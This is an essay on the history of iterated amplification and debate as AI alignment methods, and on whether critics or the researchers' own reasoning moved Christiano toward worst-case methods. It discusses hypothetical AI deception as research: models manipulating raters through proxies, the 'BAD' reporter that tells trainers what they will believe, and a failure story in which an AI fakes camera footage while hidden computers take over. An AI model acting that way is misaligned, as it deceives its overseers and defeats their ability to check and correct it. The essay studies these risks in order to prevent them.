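# What turned the amplification and debate program toward worst-case methods: outside critique or its own discoveries?

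## What were amplification and debate meant to do?

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on work that people can neither do themselves nor check. Paul Christiano proposed amplification, Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, and they developed both at OpenAI. Both methods are part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and they overlap so much that they amount to one research program. By the end of 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI, started a small organization and moved to methods meant to work even in the worst case, while other researchers continued working on debate. The program had prominent critics from 2018 on, but its own researchers were also hard on their ideas, so it is not obvious who or what turned it toward worst-case methods.

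### Where human feedback runs out

In the usual form of human feedback, a person watches a simulated robot attempt a backflip twice, or reads two answers from a language model, and marks the better one. Training then adjusts the system to produce more of what raters prefer. Raters must be able to recognize a good backflip, even if they can't do one themselves.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by what people can still contribute. The first level is tasks people can demonstrate, such as labeling an image, followed by tasks they can only judge, such as the backflip. With harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice unless someone points it out. The claimed flaw may itself be spurious, which calls for another objection, and still harder tasks may need further rounds of objections.

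In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the hardest tasks as "beyond human scale". Their examples are economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. Waiting for outcomes does not help much when, as with a new transit system, the next data point arrives about ten years later. Trainers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users.

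This can happen without malice, because training strengthens whatever raises the rating. Once a system understands more than its rater, a wrong answer that looks right gets as high a rating as a right one. The gap in understanding widens as systems improve, which is why the problem interested these researchers in 2018, even though no language model could yet hold a decent conversation.

They also required a safe training method to be competitive, meaning that it should perform nearly as well as the unsafe alternative, because developers would otherwise be less likely to use it.

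### Iterated amplification

A person who cannot check an answer alone could perhaps check it with a team of assistants, and those assistants can be copies of the model in training. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives the standard account of this scheme. Here, H is the person and A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on are the successive models. A[0] learns to do small tasks simply by imitating H.

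Now suppose someone asks which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H writes ten smaller questions (which design costs less to maintain, which serves the outer districts better, what could go wrong with each) and gives each to a copy of A[0]. H then weighs the ten answers and settles on a reply. H and the ten copies together are the amplified system. It is slow and resource-intensive, but its replies should be better than anything A[0] produces alone. In the distillation step, the trainers collect many such questions and replies and train a new model, A[1], to give the same replies directly. In the next round, H works with ten copies of A[1], each about as good as the whole previous team, and A[2] is trained to imitate their replies.

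The structure being imitated grows quickly with each round. A[1] imitates H plus ten workers, A[2] imitates a structure with 100 workers at the bottom, and A[6] imitates a tree in which each question splits into ten, six levels deep. That tree has 1,000,000 leaf questions, with 111,111 questions above them for someone to split and put back together. Nobody ever builds the whole tree. In any one round H sees one question, ten subquestions and ten answers, and no human or model needs to see more than one small piece of the tree. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues wrote, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

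The trainers discard the tree at the end. The finished model may solve the problem in a way that looks nothing like the splitting. This helps keep the method competitive, because treating a problem as a whole is often far more efficient than splitting it up. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect such a model to need about as many resources to run as any other, but left open how many the training would take.

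AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, works in a similar way. Its network suggests moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no outside score, so a good answer is defined only by how H chooses to split questions and combine the replies. This was attractive because the model would pick up H's values along with its skills, but it also leaves nothing outside the loop to catch an error.

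Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. To reduce the number of calls to H, the human's role in the method, they trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, and used it to generate most of the training data. Amplification did almost as well as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But H in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm that already knew the right way to split each problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

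### Debate

Debate uses the same tree but covers only a small part of it. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and that copy wins while the other loses. Over many rounds, training rewards whatever wins. After training, the developers can skip the debate and take the model's answer directly.

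Suppose one debater on the transit question says the first design is better and defends that conclusion with ten subanswers. If the conclusion is false, either the subanswers do not support it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is false. The opponent, who thinks the conclusion is wrong, challenges one subanswer, such as the cost estimate. The first debater defends the estimate with ten more claims, the opponent picks the one on maintenance, and they continue until they reach a single figure in the accounts of a comparable city, which the judge can look up. After six steps, the judge has checked one leaf out of 1,000,000. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that if a capable opponent has searched the tree for a bad leaf and the one it picks turns out to be sound, that is evidence for the whole tree.

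A debate gives the judge good evidence only if the opponent is strong and the judge does not stop early. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements would have felt sure of the answer and might have been wrong. Debate therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

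They backed this with a theorem from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm J that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, J can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater may supply a hint x, J can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The answer is then yes if J(q, x) = 1 for some x. With an opponent, the answer is yes if there is some x such that J(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every" to this condition. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, J can solve the problems in PSPACE with the debaters' help. PSPACE contains every problem that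 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

That class is very large. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps. Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is false, either one of the half counts is also false or the two don't add up to the total, which the judge can check. Bob names the false half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, so the judge needs to do only twenty additions and one primality check.

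Amplification has the same theoretical reach as debate. PSPACE can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They saw one advantage in debate, which is that a strong opponent looks for the right subquestions, whereas in amplification a human, or a model of one, has to think of them. If the judge can compare any two vacation spots, a debate can find the best of a thousand in two steps, because one debater names a spot and the opponent names a better one if it exists. Amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparison.

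The theorem is only limited evidence about real debates, and Irving and colleagues themselves called the complexity results "analogies only". It lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, and that judge never gets tired or biased, as human judges can. A more serious problem is that it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In the transit tree, the honest debater must say at the first step which of ten subanswers is false, though each rests on 100,000 leaves. A debater with unlimited computing power would know which one, but a real model may be sure that an argument fails somewhere and be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano later called this an obfuscated argument.

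The assumption has nonetheless lasted. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) states the result for "unbounded debaters and polynomial-time judges", and adds that the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) keeps the same general framework, in which human judgment is a black box that the debaters and the judge can query.

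The 2018 paper has one experiment, which uses images of handwritten digits in place of language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest debater had an advantage in this game, where neither debater could lie about a pixel and the dishonest one had to commit to a single wrong digit in advance.

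### What both methods take for granted

Both methods rest on two assumptions. The first is that people can split hard thinking into small pieces that someone can handle without seeing the rest. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Someone who cannot defend the whole network can still break the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

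Christiano and colleagues thought this was a modest requirement. The team of copies does not have to be efficient. If ten copies do even 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from, and human organizations manage as much despite office politics. That argument shows how the process can start, but not how far it can go. If the gain halved with each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement would level off at about 21%. Cotra therefore made a much stronger assumption, that some people, given enough time, memory and assistants, can push their abilities arbitrarily far. Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, set out to test this with human workers. In its approach, called factored cognition, separate workers answer small parts of a hard question without ever seeing the whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate as closely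 related to factored cognition, since a debate also narrows down to a claim that is easy to verify.

The other assumption is that safety survives both the splitting and the imitation. The argument works like a proof by induction. A[0] is safe because it copies a well-meaning person on small tasks. If A[n] is safe, then H working with several copies of A[n] is safe, and so is A[n+1], which imitates them. If any step fails, the argument fails for every later step. In his replies in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano described the aim as building weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combining them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeating the process. He did not hold that a system must be safe because its parts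 are.

Debate also depends on this assumption, but in a different place. It trains models to win rather than to imitate, so honesty must be the winning strategy, and a verdict on one small piece must be a reliable guide to the whole.

Barnes, crediting the idea to Christiano, told Filan that the aim is for the overseer to know everything the model knows. If both assumptions hold, people could then ask a model whether it was deceiving them and find out. The methods were not meant to fix mistakes that come from the model's own ignorance, such as Barnes's example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it has never learned what cliffs are.

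### People and dates

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Barnes came to OpenAI from DeepMind, where she had been research assistant to its chief scientist, Shane Legg. Dario Amodei was an author of both 2018 papers. The main dates are these:

- December 2014 to October 2016: Christiano publishes the first posts on the idea. They describe an assistant whose overseer gets help from the assistant itself, then the ideal of a person who can consult endless copies of that same person, then the general problem of making a weak system into a better one by calling it many times.
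- October 2017: Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) draws the parallel with Go.
- May 2018: Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the debate paper. On 19 May, according to LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an index of posts on the subject, Yudkowsky's critique appears with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky had written it by 16 March.
- October 2018: OpenAI announces iterated amplification on the 22nd, alongside the paper. A week later Christiano (2018) begins to republish the older posts as a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum.
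- June and July 2020: Christiano writes about inaccessible information, which is what a model knows but its trainers can neither check nor obtain by generalizing from what they can check, and then about "learning the prior", a different way of training.
- December 2020: Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments.
- March 2021: Christiano sets out the worst-case method, which rejects any training method for which one plausible story of failure can be told.
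- April 2021: Barnes tells Filan that she no longer works on debate and that Christiano is starting a research organization. On the 28th, by the record in the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* entry, Christiano takes questions on the AI Alignment Forum.
- December 2021: Christiano appears on Filan's podcast as a researcher at the new organization, the Alignment Research Center. The same month the center publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its supervisors cannot observe.

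### Four possible causes and four tests

Four things could have turned Christiano and his colleagues toward worst-case methods. Critics outside the program may have persuaded them that its central assumptions were wrong. The researchers may have found the decisive problems themselves by thinking through how each method would fail. Experiments may have gone badly, with people unable to split questions or judge debates. Or the cause may have been job changes, since Christiano and others left OpenAI, and someone who founds a new organization is free to pick a new agenda. These causes can combine, since a critic's remark can start a researcher's own reasoning, and a change of mind can as easily be the reason for leaving a job as the result of it.

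Distinguishing the influence of outside critique from that of the program's own discoveries takes four tests. The first is whether the supposed cause came before the change. If Christiano described a problem in print before any critic did, it was not a critic's discovery. This test is better at ruling causes out than in, since Yudkowsky's objections of March 2018 came before nearly everything that needs explaining. The second test is whether the content of the supposed cause matches the later reason for changing. An objection to imitation explains little if that reason concerns facts that a model has learned and people cannot check.

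One test of a proposed cause is whether the people concerned credited it. Their own accounts are the most direct evidence, although researchers may remember their reasoning better than the remark that prompted it, and few people explain in a technical post why they left an employer. Another test is whether the change would have happened without that cause. Nobody can rerun 2018 to 2021 to find out, so the evidence has to be indirect: whether several people reached the same conclusion separately, whether colleagues who stayed at OpenAI also changed direction, and whether the change had already begun before the event that supposedly caused it.

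## Which problems did the proponents find by their own reasoning, and when?

Christiano said he had concluded by early 2018 that iterated amplification lacked something fundamental. This was months before OpenAI announced amplification and three years before he published the worst-case method in *My research methodology* (2021). He gave this account in the comments on that post, replying to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized new work in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah had recalled that people raised hard cases for amplification as early as 2016, such as translation by people who know only one of the two languages, and asked what had changed to make Christiano start work on a different algorithm.

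### The account Christiano gave in 2021

Christiano replied that someone could probably always have told a story of how amplification might fail. His optimism perhaps peaked in 2016, when he was halfway through writing up ALBA, an early version of the scheme. By the end of that post he basically had a story of how it might fail. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification could plausibly work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients".

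In 2016 he answered the translation example by suggesting that amplification might do the learning itself. Workers deep in the tree of questions could compare passages of text, test guesses about the grammar and pass their findings upward. That left open whether this learning would stay safe, which he considered a big and ambitious problem. Around the same time he began to think that amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a set of starting beliefs that would determine what to conclude from evidence.

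Christiano's views then changed more slowly, largely because he turned to applied work in 2016. By early 2018 he was thinking about the theory more and discussing it with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving, who was never as worried. Christiano thought this was partly because he was looking at the worst case, while Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. They had discussed the same difficulty and published the debate paper together that May, so the difficulty alone can't explain why only one of them changed direction. Christiano seems to have held amplification to a worst-case standard, under which one plausible failure was enough to reject a method, well before he wrote that standard down.

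### A search that nobody can split up

The difficulty concerns learning from data. Training a neural network to predict a city's traffic searches over a huge number of possible descriptions of the city, adjusting the network repeatedly until it predicts past traffic well. To match the result, amplification's tree of workers would have to do the same search in pieces.

Suppose two workers compare three theories, each using half of the data. Theory A scores 10 on the first half and 2 on the second, theory B scores 2 and 10, and theory C scores 8 on both. If each worker reports only the best theory for their half, the first names A and the second names B. Theory C fits the whole dataset best, with 16 points against 12 for each of the others, but the person who combines the answers never hears of it. Each worker therefore has to report a score for every theory. That is easy with three theories,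 but a theory with just 100 yes-or-no details has more than 10^30 versions, and each worker would have to score them all.

Christiano's example of such an intermediate result, in his reply to Shah under *My research methodology*, is a set of summary statistics from each half of a dataset. He expected that the model that imitates the tree could not supply these statistics. They are too large for it to memorize, and it can't recompute them when someone asks a question because the search took far more computation than the model can spend on one answer.

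An ordinary network avoids the problem because training keeps only the result of the search and discards the rejected candidates, along with most of what could show why the result is good. Debate has the same problem as amplification. A debater can claim that a certain description of the city predicts well, but the reasons for preferring it come from a search that neither debater can repeat during the debate.

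This argument is not a proof. Ordinary training never explicitly scores every theory, and perhaps some clever way of dividing the work would not need to either. Christiano saw no such way, but even in 2021 he did not think it obvious that the approach must fail, and he said nobody had written up very clean arguments.

Christiano also thought that even if a model could memorize a very large tree, amplification and debate would probably not work with it, for the kinds of reasons Barnes gave in her report on debate. He thought this should have been obvious in advance, but there had been too many possibly broken parts to give each one enough attention. So he did not arrive at all of his later pessimism by reasoning alone.

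### What the posts of 2016 to 2019 confirm

Christiano said he had been slow to see the difficulty partly because he didn't yet know what a safe overseer would need. In 2016 and 2017 he had only a vague idea of "informed oversight", which means giving the overseer enough knowledge to judge what a system is doing. Taylor and colleagues (2016), at MIRI, also included this problem in their survey of eight research areas, asking how to train systems to act in ways that an intelligent overseer can meaningfully assess.

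His examples of the problem changed over time. An early one was an AI that produces art for an overseer who can't tell original work from plagiarism, so training may reward copying. That overseer might only need to know where the work came from. In a later post, his example was an AI that defends a computer system. The overseer may see every log file the AI sees and still not understand what the AI understands about them, so more data would not help.

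Around January 2019 he tried to state in general terms what such an overseer needs, and called the property universality. A question-answering system A is universal if, for any computation C, a version of A with slightly more resources than C is better informed than C. An overseer helped by such a system would not have to worry that C had useful information the overseer lacked.

To define "better informed", Christiano brought in the beliefs of a third party. Write 𝔼ᴬ[X] for A's estimate of some quantity X, 𝔼ᶜ[X] for C's estimate and 𝔼[X] for the third party's. Then A dominates C if

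𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the third party learns about what A and C believe, it goes with A. Suppose the third party hears that A puts the chance of a break-in on a server at 70% and C puts it at 20%. It should then settle on 70%, and not on a compromise such as 45%. If C's estimate moved it at all, C would have some information that A lacked.

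Most computations don't state their beliefs, so Christiano allowed any reasonable way of inferring them from behavior. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if the number were composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime. Likewise, one can infer from a chess program's moves which positions it believes are winning. To count as universal, A has to do better than C under every reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs.

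The hard cases in this post are small-scale examples of machine learning. C searches over programs until it finds one that gives the right answers to old questions, then applies that program to new ones. If the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", workers in the tree can follow the steps, see that the rules fit the past and come to trust them. The workers have a harder task if the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob, because they need a way to get from the atoms to what Alice and Bob are doing and thinking. In the strangest case, the program fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and takes a stock market forecast from one corner. The forecasts may have an excellent record even though nobody can say what the rest of the table implies about the world.

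Christiano was fairly hopeful about bridges at that point. He thought finding one might not be much harder than finding the simulation, though he called the discussion speculative. He was less hopeful about methods that developers could use. He listed several forms of amplification and debate and thought none was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. This mechanism resembles the "extra ingredients" of his later account, and he published the discussion two years before Shah asked. He also thanked Irving for discussing many of the ideas, which fits what he said later about their conversations.

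The universality post confirms the order of events but not the date, since it appeared almost a year after early 2018. In an interview from October 2018, a little closer to that time, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or refuse and permanently give up a large class of things the AI could do for them. He clearly had the problem in mind by then, but the example doesn't show that he already doubted amplification could solve it.

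Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (16 September 2019) took up a related question. He later said that this post too came out of his effort to work out what safety required. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence for some arbitrary purpose, people could use AI to pursue an equally competitive strategy for their own purposes. But people can use such a strategy only if they can recognize it as good for them, so the assumption also depends on what the overseer knows.

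### Inaccessible information

In June 2020 Christiano described the problem in a simpler form. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. The trainers can check its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. To predict her well, the model may have formed a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But the trainers can't check a claim about her thoughts, and the model can predict her words without describing her thoughts.

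Christiano counted information as accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or if it comes by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gives the right answers on checkable questions also gives the right answers on others. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day by simulating physics may also be able to predict the next year. Christiano called this kind of transfer "dicey", and it counts only if the answers are correct. If a model that does well on checkable questions gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg, that weight has not become accessible. He thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts, because the model would need extra machinery to put its internal picture into words.

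Much of what people care about is of this kind. They can check their bank statement, but they want to know how much money they really have. They can see their screen, but they want to know whether someone has broken into the computer.

The obvious remedy is to train the model to describe what it knows. Trainers can reward correct answers where they can check them, and consistent and plausible answers where they can't. Christiano compared two models that such training could produce, both built on a model M that already predicts accessible facts well. The first, M*, uses M's machinery to report honestly what is going on in Alice's head. The second, which he called BAD, gives whichever answer the training penalizes least. Asked whether Alice is happy, M* translates its representation of her mind into words, while BAD predicts which answer the trainers will find most believable.

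BAD has two advantages over M*. First, it needs only a small addition to M, while M* needs a way to translate everything M has learned into human terms. M is already good at accessible predictions, and predicting the penalty is one of these because the trainers must be able to compute it. Second, BAD should score at least as well as M* by the time both are about as capable as people, because it can give the true answer whenever that scores best. BAD scores better if the true answer sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers. If the trainers do everything right, the two models score the same, and the trainers may have little control over which one they get.

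Christiano expected that people who did without such knowledge and relied only on accessible facts would lose to AI systems. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality, and would lose to companies that took those things into account. Almost any accessible long-term goal would do for an AI system, but people need access to one particular thing, how well their own lives and society are really going.

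In *My research methodology*, Christiano turned this into a failure story for both amplification and debate. An AI learns a model of the physical world from a lot of video. The model can also predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, which makes it economically valuable. Nobody can divide the work of finding such a model among assistants or debaters. Developers who refuse to use it fall behind competitors, but if they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show people convincing fake footage. The plan would look good to the people judging it, because amplification gives them no way to ask what is happening off-screen.

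In June 2020 he judged that amplification or debate was not very likely to be a scalable solution on its own, because sooner or later a system would learn something that no amount of amplification produces, and models trained to imitate the amplified person would never acquire it. He saw a significant chance that ideas unlike either method would make most of the details of amplification obsolete. Yet he called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, since it dealt with the more obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as speed and experience. He didn't think any rival approach had made progress on inaccessible information.

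Christiano listed several possible ways forward but had doubts about them. BAD first has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, so a training process that favored less computation might favor honesty. But training on simplicity also seemed important for good performance, so developers could not just drop it. Another idea was to require two models that can't communicate to tell a consistent story, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest story to agree on. He thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work.

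### Imitative generalization

A month later, in *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a fix that he later called imitative generalization. The method searches for a description of the world that people can understand, and lets people draw the conclusions from it.

Training an ordinary network favors some descriptions of the data over others for reasons that have little to do with what a sensible person would believe. The network may end up with whichever solution the training procedure finds most easily. This may not matter much while new questions resemble the old ones, because every description that fits the old data gives similar answers. When the new questions are different, the network's built-in bias toward some descriptions, called its prior, can determine the answer, whereas Christiano wanted a person's beliefs to determine it.

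Let D be a set of old questions x with known answers y, and let D* be a set of new questions. The trainers look for notes z, written so that a person can read them, that make the following sum as large as possible:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible the person finds the notes. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person gives to the known answer after reading them, and the sum runs over all of D.

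Suppose D covers ten winter days in a city, with a street photograph from each day and a record of whether the buses ran late. The buses were usually late when it rained, and the photographs from those days are full of umbrellas. Multiplying a note's plausibility by the probability it gives to the ten results is equivalent to adding the logarithms of the two.

| Note given to the person | Plausibility | Probability of the ten results | Product |
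|---|---|---|---|
| Rain slows the buses | 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Umbrellas slow the buses | 1 in 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.000035 |
| Delays are random | 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The note about rain wins, though the one about umbrellas fits the data equally well. Suppose D* consists of sunny summer days when people carry parasols. A person who has read the winning note expects the buses to be on time. A network trained only on the winter photographs might have learned to look for umbrellas, in which case it would predict delays.

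Since D* may be very large, people answer only a random sample of its questions. The trainers then train a model to imitate those answers and use it to answer the rest. The model only has to handle more questions of the same kind as those in the sample, because people have already done the generalizing from winter to summer.

Readers soon found a gap in this last step. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that if training uses N answers and the model then answers 10N questions, the model could give a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. With N = 1,000, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterward. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average behavior and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he replied that without the notes, trainers didn't even know enough to tell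 whether a given behavior was good or bad.

The method was supposed to reach inaccessible information through the notes. If a description of Alice's thoughts helps predict what she says, it should appear there, in words people can read.

But the notes may have to be very long. One reader suggested that if D recorded the movements of the planets, z might be the laws of physics, which are short. Christiano instead expected z to be about as large as the network it had to compete with. He admitted that finding such notes seemed "really hard" and might in some sense be the original problem in another form. When he wrote the post, he imagined notes much larger than a network, which people would use with the help of amplification or debate. He later moved away from this idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments.

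The first repair kept amplification as one of its parts. Irving, who had been less worried in 2018, later worked on the idea as well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* is an attempt to explain a set of issues he raised in a follow-up post, *Learning the smooth prior*. By the time he replied to Shah, Christiano had also found a story of how the basic version of imitative generalization could fail.

### How far to trust the account

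Christiano dated the change from memory three years later, and a reply he wrote in June 2020 seems at first to contradict his dates. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often questioned his proposals, had asked whether Christiano's post on inaccessible information meant that he had become more pessimistic about amplification or was only explaining existing doubts. Christiano replied that the post did not reflect growing pessimism about amplification or alignment overall. He was trying to identify the hard cases, which he suspected would also be hard for other strategies. He published a different algorithm a month later.

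Dai asked about this in 2021, under *My research methodology*. Christiano answered that the June 2020 post dealt with basically the same hard cases as the universality post of about 18 months earlier, and that he had meant more to clarify them than to announce a change of view. The posts support him. The gap between predicting Alice and describing her thoughts is the same as the gap between the simulated atoms and the people in the room. He had also written at the start of the June post that he intended it mainly to clarify, not to present new ideas, so he did not make up this explanation afterward. But the verdict on amplification and debate is blunter in the June post, and there is much less of the earlier hope about bridges.

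He also told Shah that his 2020 write-ups were largely catching up in public, although his thinking had become clearer in the meantime. If so, the date of each post is only the latest date by which he had seen the problem. His account is therefore plausible but hard to refute, since a post from 2019 or 2020 fits a discovery in early 2018 as well as a later one. The posts firmly establish only that by about January 2019 he thought amplification and debate needed additional mechanisms. Even that was nearly two years before he and Barnes described obfuscated arguments, and well before he left OpenAI.

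The amplification paper of October 2018 is weak evidence against the earlier date, because Christiano was still promoting the method in public months after he says he had concluded that it wasn't enough. But in a June 2020 post he both doubted that amplification would be enough and called it the best strategy available, and he may have held the same two views in 2018.

The main text of *My research methodology* describes a sequence in which human feedback fails, amplification fixes that failure but has its own, and imitative generalization fixes amplification. In the comments, Christiano gave a less tidy account, in which he had some idea of how amplification might fail almost from the start and took years to decide how much it mattered. He credited the change to working through many examples and named no critic. But he also described much of his progress as "a personal journey of rediscovering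 things that other people already knew", so even if he found the problem by his own reasoning, he was not necessarily the first to see it.

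## What did outside critics object to, and did it matter?

Before Christiano published the worst-case method, critics outside the program had raised most of the problems that later troubled him. He usually agreed that the problems were real, but for several years he did not accept that any of them was fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known attack on amplification. Wei Dai asked narrower questions over a longer period and came closer to the reason Christiano eventually gave for turning to worst-case methods. Both men discussed the proposal with Christiano directly, so it is hard to say who thought of what first.

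### Yudkowsky's objections of March 2018

Yudkowsky wrote his critique on 16 March 2018, and it came out almost unedited in May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. In general, he thought the proposal left too many details open. When he raised an objection, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another problem worse, and Yudkowsky could not find one consistent set of choices that made the whole scheme work. He also warned that he might have misread the proposal.

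One objection was that a system of safe parts need not be safe. Yudkowsky adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows only English follows rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible replies in Chinese. If the whole room understands Chinese, the person inside still doesn't, and can't use the room's understanding to get what they want. In the same way, workers who each see a small piece of a plan can't pass their good intentions on to the plan. Christiano had described to him a system of people who live for one day and route messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

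Christiano agreed that even well-meaning workers could introduce harmful optimization when they combined their work. His own post *universality and security amplification* gives the example of a group that first asks what the user wants, then asks which behavior best satisfies those wants. Both questions seem harmless, but the second starts a search for the highest-scoring behavior, and nothing in that search keeps the user in control.

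Yudkowsky also thought such a bureaucracy could not invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training uses the slope of the error to decide which way to change each weight. Knowing how the slope itself changes would help show how far to go, but for a network with a million weights, the full table of these second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization calculates the table's effect in one direction at a time without writing the table out.

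Hessian-free optimization was already out of date in 2018, but Yudkowsky picked it because it has no everyday counterpart. People can get a feel for second derivatives from acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He considered workers who each live for one day, start with arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He thought they would either never invent the method or invent it by running a program they don't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. In the second case, the program does the thinking, and the workers can't tell whether it is using the method for good or evil.

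Christiano replied that an obvious way to find out was to "actually run the experiment", though not on inventing new algorithms, which was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He first wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely which tasks should fail, because he thought short-lived workers could do things that, to him, looked even harder. He called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

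In the comments, one reader thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thinks for a year. But this reader doubted that 10,000,000 scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though together they would have almost 10,000 times as much thinking time. A scientist can absorb what others have found and add to it in a week but not in ten minutes, so the knowledge would exist only in the arrangement of the workers, who would become "human transistors". Christiano suggested that a group could hold a theory in pieces, with one person responsible for each constraint it imposes, and asked what a scientist who held the whole theory could do that such a group could not. In his summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't split easily,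 but he expected experiments to show whether that was right.

The objection about imitation began with an advantage Yudkowsky liked. An exact imitation of a decent person is as decent as the original, which would avoid a problem with training on results. Trainers can check that a program solves Rubik's cubes, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. If they reward only solved cubes, they have no protection against hidden behavior. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would add only what that programmer would add.

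However, Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. A machine that plays Go so much like the Japanese master Shusaku that a scholar can't tell them apart needs more ability than one that merely beats him. An AI able to imitate a whole person exactly would therefore be dangerously powerful. If the imitation is inexact, whether it can be trusted depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano identical to him except for being 5 IQ points less intelligent would still be fairly trustworthy, but one that merely passed for human in conversation could differ from a person in any way that people can't detect.

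Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. It depended on informed oversight and on reliability, by which he meant finding or ruling out the situations in which a model would behave badly. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. This reply bears more on the later change than Yudkowsky's objection does, because Yudkowsky had concentrated on imitation, whereas inaccessible information is a problem for informed oversight.

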